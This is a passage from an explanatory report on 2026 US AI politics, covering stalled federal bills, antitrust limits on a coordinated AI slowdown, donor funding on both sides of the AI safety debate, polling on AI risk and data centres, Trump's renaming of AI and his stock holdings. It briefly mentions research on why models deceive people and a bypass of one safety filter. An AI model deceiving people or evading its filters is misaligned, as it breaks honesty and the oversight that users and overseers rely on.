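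Congress could provide all of this but has not. The Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. OpenAI has proposed turning the main state laws into federal law, strengthening CAISI and then stopping states from adding more laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Conner describes two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. None of these proposals appears to have become law, and any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends.

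### Discretion or fixed rules

The June action shows why a president might need room to act without waiting for Congress. Officials intervened three days after Fable's release, and nobody writing a law in 2025 would have known that the problem would be a specific way to bypass one filter. AEI, a free-market think tank, also warns that a licensing system could become a barrier that protects established companies, and it prefers standards that develop from experience.

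These are good reasons to keep technical details out of a law, but they don't justify secrecy or the lack of an appeal. The barrier that AEI fears can also arise without a law, because the big companies have seen the secret framework and most of their smaller rivals haven't.

Aviation has both kinds of control. An aircraft maker must satisfy published rules before it can sell a new model, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a model by emergency order. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the model under the published rules without catching the fault, partly because it had let Boeing do much of the checking itself. This supports Trump's view that somebody needs the power to act quickly. It is also a reason to worry about the September accord, in which companies run their own controls and pay their own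 auditors.

Conner would accept something close to the aviation model. He thinks a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous AI model, as long as the government has to disclose its reasons, a court can review them and Congress can overrule the decision. Anthropic took a similar position on the day it lost its models, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Amodei had called for such a power days before the government used a cruder version of it against Anthropic.

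### Why the companies can't simply agree to slow down

American law also discourages the companies from slowing down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to improve their models more slowly, their customers would wait longer for better products, which is the sort of harm the act is meant to prevent.

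Saying that the agreement is for safety may not protect it under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, and said that anyone who wanted an exception should ask Congress.

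Amodei has therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman thinks safety work can proceed without one. Since September, OpenAI has paused its most advanced training and Anthropic has delayed a model, both without a waiver, which partly supports Altman's view. Companies can also use outside evaluators without an agreement between rivals. But Altman's answer does not address a shared limit on speed, the part of Amodei's plan that would keep a cautious company from falling behind.

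The legal risk proved real on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the AP reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The public evidence looks thin. Competitors can hold the same opinion without having agreed to act on it, and Altman's promise to "do the same" as Anthropic was about evaluators, not speed. Still, a company that loses an antitrust case has to pay three times the damages, so the AI companies' lawyers will probably tell them to say as little as possible to their rivals.

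In November the US Chamber of Commerce published experts' answers on this subject in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense if a broad exemption could shelter an ordinary cartel. Guidance has a weakness too, because the subscribers could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to. Congress could write a much narrower exemption, as it did in 2015 to let companies share information about cyber threats.

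The president can't exempt companies from antitrust law by himself. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend an agreement to raise prices by showing that federal officials knew about it and tacitly approved. Trump's signature on the September accord would therefore give the AI companies little protection if they later used their meetings to agree on a slower pace.

Frontier AI companies would be on safer legal ground lobbying Congress for a mandatory wait between rounds of self-improvement than agreeing on one among themselves. Antitrust law allows competitors to lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition. If Congress ordered every frontier company to wait, each could obey without making an agreement with the others.

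## Whether the opposition to AI is organised or widely shared

"Negative forces" and "conspiracy" are claims about who is behind the criticism of AI, so evidence can support or undermine them. Some of the opposition is organised. Rich donors pay for research and campaigns about AI's dangers, while technology investors pay for campaigns against regulation. But a conspiracy must also be secret, and Trump's claim is true only if the conspirators are the reason people object to AI and data centres.

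### The money behind the warnings

David Sacks had made a more detailed version of this accusation ten months earlier, when he was Trump's adviser on AI. In November 2025 he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to a small circle of donors:

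- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook
- Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype
- Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency network Ethereum
- Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and who later went to prison for fraud

Weiss-Blatt links all four to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Some of its members think preventing human extinction should come first. By her count, these donors have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce the risk that AI causes a catastrophe on that scale.

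Much of this is true, and it matters because a few people with similar beliefs have probably had a large influence on which dangers researchers study and which groups can afford to hire staff. Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX also all invested in Anthropic, whose chief executive later called for a slowdown. But very little of this is secret. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was by far the largest donor in Weiss-Blatt's account, and it publishes a list of its grants.

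The total is also a poor measure of what Sacks called "propaganda money", because it includes technical research. Open Philanthropy has funded alignment work at AI companies, for example. A grant to study why models deceive people may produce alarming findings, but that doesn't make the research propaganda. To support Sacks's claim, someone would have to separate the grants that paid for campaigning from the rest and show that the campaigns changed people's minds.

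As evidence for that last step, Sacks offered the survey he later cited at Davos. He attributed the gap between China (83% positive about AI) and the United States (39%) to the donors' money. However, the polling company Ipsos had asked the same question in a survey published in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and found 78% in China and 35% in the United States. The gap already existed then, and Americans became slightly more positive while the campaign was supposedly turning them against AI.

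Sacks has his own interest in the matter, because light regulation would probably help the technology companies that his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, invests in.

### The money behind the backlash

Tyler Johnston made the opposite accusation in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and another attacked METR, the evaluator that Amodei had praised. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

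Johnston traced much of this activity to accounts linked to the AI industry or the White House. They included Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with industry ties, as well as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Sacks's podcast, *All-In*. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

This is good evidence that people with money at stake spread the attacks, but weaker evidence that they coordinated them. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by then, and his opponents would have replied in the same few days even if nobody had organised them. Johnston also chose accounts because they were making these attacks, so his sample can't show how much of the wider scepticism about AI safety comes from the industry. He acknowledges that some busy accounts had no known industry ties, and that safety groups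 are also well funded. Payments or shared instructions would be much stronger evidence of a coordinated campaign.

Johnston isn't neutral either. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies, so he belongs to the movement whose critics he was investigating. OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025 during its legal fight with Elon Musk.

Election spending is easier to trace. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman also gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump (Novaknown, *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official*, 2026). On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026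 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

Comparing these sums with Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion doesn't show that the safety side spends ten times as much, because her figure covers many years and includes a lot of laboratory research. American charities also can't legally support candidates, whereas a super PAC exists to influence elections. Both sides are organised and well funded, and AI companies are paying for some of the work on each.

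### What Americans told pollsters

If Trump were right, worry about AI should be much rarer outside the groups that receive this money. NBC News surveyed more than 7,000 adults and released the results on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings can't have caused the concern the poll found. Seventy per cent were more worried than excited about AI, including 64% of Republicans, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). Eighty-one per cent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it.

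A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, is the best single check on whether people want AI to slow down. The pollsters asked 2,140 adults whether AI was developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". The interviews ran from 24 to 28 September, after Trump had spent two weeks attacking the warnings. Respondents came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, so a campaign group could not have filled it with supporters. The AP and NORC paid for the poll themselves (AP-NORC, 2026).

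The majority included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The margin of error for Republicans was 4.7 points, so their true figure could be just under half. Even then, too many Republicans would share the worry for Trump to blame it on "Radical Left Dumocrats".

In the same poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Trump's main argument against slowing down therefore rests on a goal that matters less to the public than the one Amodei emphasises.

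In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. That wording matters because people often favour safety when a pollster doesn't mention a drawback. Given four options for how fast companies should go, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it, which is closer to Amodei's position than to Sanders's.

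Novaknown, citing the fact-checking organisation Poynter, reports another poll in which 68% backed a bill to slow AI down. It does not give the question's wording or describe the sample, so the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results are better evidence.

Despite these majorities, few Americans see AI as a priority for the government. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that only 16% named it as one in a September survey by Navigator Research, a Democratic-leaning polling project. That was more than double the share in December but far behind the cost of living and jobs. Republicans also feel less strongly about AI's risks than Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious" in a poll from 18 to 21 September.

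### Extinction, jobs and electricity bills

Trump's posts treated every worry about AI as part of the same hoax. Ipsos asked about several of these worries separately in a poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. The table shows the share of adults who saw a "high risk" of each outcome, as reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Possible result of AI's growth | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
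|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | Majority | Majority |
| People can't make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% | 66% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% |

Extinction came last, at about half the figure for jobs. Quinnipiac found that a higher share, 73%, were concerned about human survival, but its question was very different. It asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and the 73% includes the 35% who were only "somewhat concerned". Someone who thinks extinction is possible but unlikely could easily say they were concerned and still not call the risk high. Even Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%, might hesitate to call it high.

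Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm by themselves. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Most Americans therefore agree with Coxon that AI is moving too fast, but only a minority fully share his reason.

Anger over data centres is different again, because a person can share it and still think that an AI takeover is nonsense. In the NBC poll, 45% strongly opposed having a data centre built in their area and 9% strongly supported it. People's reasons are mostly practical. A July poll of 3,424 adults found that most were at least somewhat concerned about the effect on local electricity prices, water supplies and power cuts. Most people in both parties wanted data centres to pay for grid upgrades and wanted limits on how many companies could build (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental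 consequences of AI*).

### Whether the money created the worry

Donors can publicise an opinion they did not create. For example, a parent whom a well-funded group puts on television may already have been worried about AI for years. Several kinds of evidence could help show whether donors created an opinion or only publicised it.

The NBC poll shows that worry about AI was not much weaker before the September warnings. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. However, Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than over the previous year. The warnings seem to have made existing worries more prominent rather than created them.

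Navigator found that opinions of AI had become much less favourable since December. Two polls nine months apart can't show when opinions changed, and the period included the Hugging Face attack and many disputes over data centres.

The public does not seem to fear what the donors want it to fear. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes sympathetically about effective altruism, told *Fortune* that most people's worries are cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". Extinction came last in the ABC poll, which supports him and suggests that $1 billion did not buy the public's opinion of AI.

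Bankman-Fried's giving ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022, yet the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% that year to 52% in 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, so this isn't a clean test of the effect of his donations, but it suggests that seeing the technology affected people more than losing one donor did.

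In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% for liberals but was still 44% for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Industry campaigns may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried, but many conservatives may simply have followed Trump. Liberals may have become more worried because they distrust him. Polling the same people just before and after his posts would help separate these explanations.

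Opposition to data centres has had some organised help. Humans First, which wants an end to new data centres, began with support from an AI safety nonprofit. A researcher could compare towns where national groups have campaigned with similar towns where they haven't. If the towns without such campaigns object just as often, outsiders are probably not the cause.

### Data centres and the midterms

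The opposition in Lordstown, Ohio, looks local. A developer wanted to build a $3.6 billion data centre on 133 acres there, and the village council tried to block it. The region needed the work, having lost 40% of its manufacturing jobs in two decades, but the project would employ about 1,600 people at the peak of construction and only 120 afterwards. "I don't have the money to pay a bigger electric bill," a 78-year-old resident told the council. Niquette and Cook (2025) reported in *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried* that, according to the mayor, four council elections in November 2025 were decided by whether the candidates opposed such projects.

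The developer offered $10.8 million for water infrastructure, and the village would have collected property taxes for years. The residents weighed that against their bills and decided it wasn't enough. They may have been wrong, but they could have reached that view without anyone conspiring.

Local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of data centre investment across the country between April and June 2025, more than in all previous quarters since 2023 combined. That figure comes from Data Center Watch, which belongs to an AI security company. Conflicts may spread further into rural areas. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* that 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas, but that companies plan to build most new ones in rural areas.

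AI had become a national issue by the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Porter (2026) reported in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* that opposition to data centres and promises to regulate AI were central to the Democrats' winning campaigns in Nevada, Texas and Ohio. The Democrats won control of Congress and were reportedly planning a series of bills on AI and data centres.

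It's hard to know how many votes the issue of AI changed. Trump's approval rating was only 36% in NBC's September poll, and 73% of adults told AP-NORC that the country was going in the wrong direction, so Democrats had plenty of other advantages. They also didn't start with a clear lead on AI, as 23% of adults trusted them more on the subject, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. The issue probably helped some candidates near unpopular projects, but it is unlikely to explain the national result.

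Trump did not reconsider after the vote. Two days later he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and would work with states that wanted to become rich "by having them". He wrote "They are GOLD" and said only "foolish leadership" would refuse. The plural fits data centres much better than superintelligence, so he was probably criticising governors and local officials who refuse building permits. Stock markets had just fallen sharply amid fears that the new Congress would slow AI down, and he also blamed the Democrats for that.

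Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects "a tsunami of new rules and oversight". That may be too much to expect at the federal level, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Towns and states can still refuse data centres without his approval.

### A new name for AI

On 19 September Trump asked his Truth Social followers to vote on a new name for artificial intelligence, with options such as "Superior Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Trump Proposes Renaming Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ten days later, on the day of the White House accord with AI companies, he signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in their communications, and his science adviser to propose a federal definition.

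The White House said the new name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today." The name, "super intelligence", is confusing because AI companies already use "superintelligence" for something they only hope to build, while the government's term also covers chatbots that draft emails.

Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, which under the new usage sounds like a ban on all AI. An official definition that covered every chatbot would also make it harder to write a law aimed only at the most powerful systems. The science adviser may produce a narrower definition, but then most of what the agencies now call "SI" would not qualify.

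On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who still uses the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" The post has no legal force, and some White House web pages still used the old term, Novaknown reported. Taken literally, his definition would cover most of the country. In a YouGov poll, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

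Industry leaders adopted the name quickly. Jensen Huang began calling data centres "super intelligence factories", and Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. Axios called the effort an attempt to "shed AI's toxic branding". If that was the purpose, it fits badly with the idea of a conspiracy by a few critics, because the new name would be a response to widespread dislike of AI.

### Trump's shares in Meta

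Also on 8 October, the government released a list of Trump's financial transactions in August, which gives values only as ranges. It shows that his accounts bought between $5 million and $25 million of shares in Meta, which develops AI and builds data centres, on 21 August. According to The News International's *Trump holds millions in Meta stock* (2026), this was the largest of 517 trades that month, which together were worth between $74.3 million and $273.3 million. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026) shows that the accounts had bought between $1 million and $5 million of Microsoft shares and a smaller amount of Nvidia earlier in August.

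The White House says that outside institutions manage Trump's accounts automatically and that neither he nor his family can direct a trade. That is a good answer to the accusation that he chose Meta because he knew what policy was coming, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because he can read the disclosures and knows which companies he owns when he makes decisions about them. Earlier presidents generally sold their individual shares or put their money in diversified funds or blind trusts, which hide the holdings from the owner. 凤凰网's *517笔交易！特朗普8月重仓Meta、布局SpaceX债券* (2026), a Chinese report on the trades, makes this comparison and notes that his accounts bought $1 million to $5 million of bonds in Musk's SpaceX two days before Trump signed a policy to expand commercial space launches.

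The shares are still a weak explanation for his views on AI. He was trying to stop states from regulating it in December 2025, eight months before the Meta purchase. His accounts held at least $858 million in 2025, so even $25 million of Meta would be only about 3% of that. It isn't clear that a slowdown would hurt Meta, whose shares rose on the first trading day after Amodei's essay while Nvidia's fell. On the day his accounts bought Meta, they also sold between $500,000 and $1 million of Nvidia and even more of AMD, another chipmaker. An investor betting against a slowdown would more likely have kept the chipmakers' shares.
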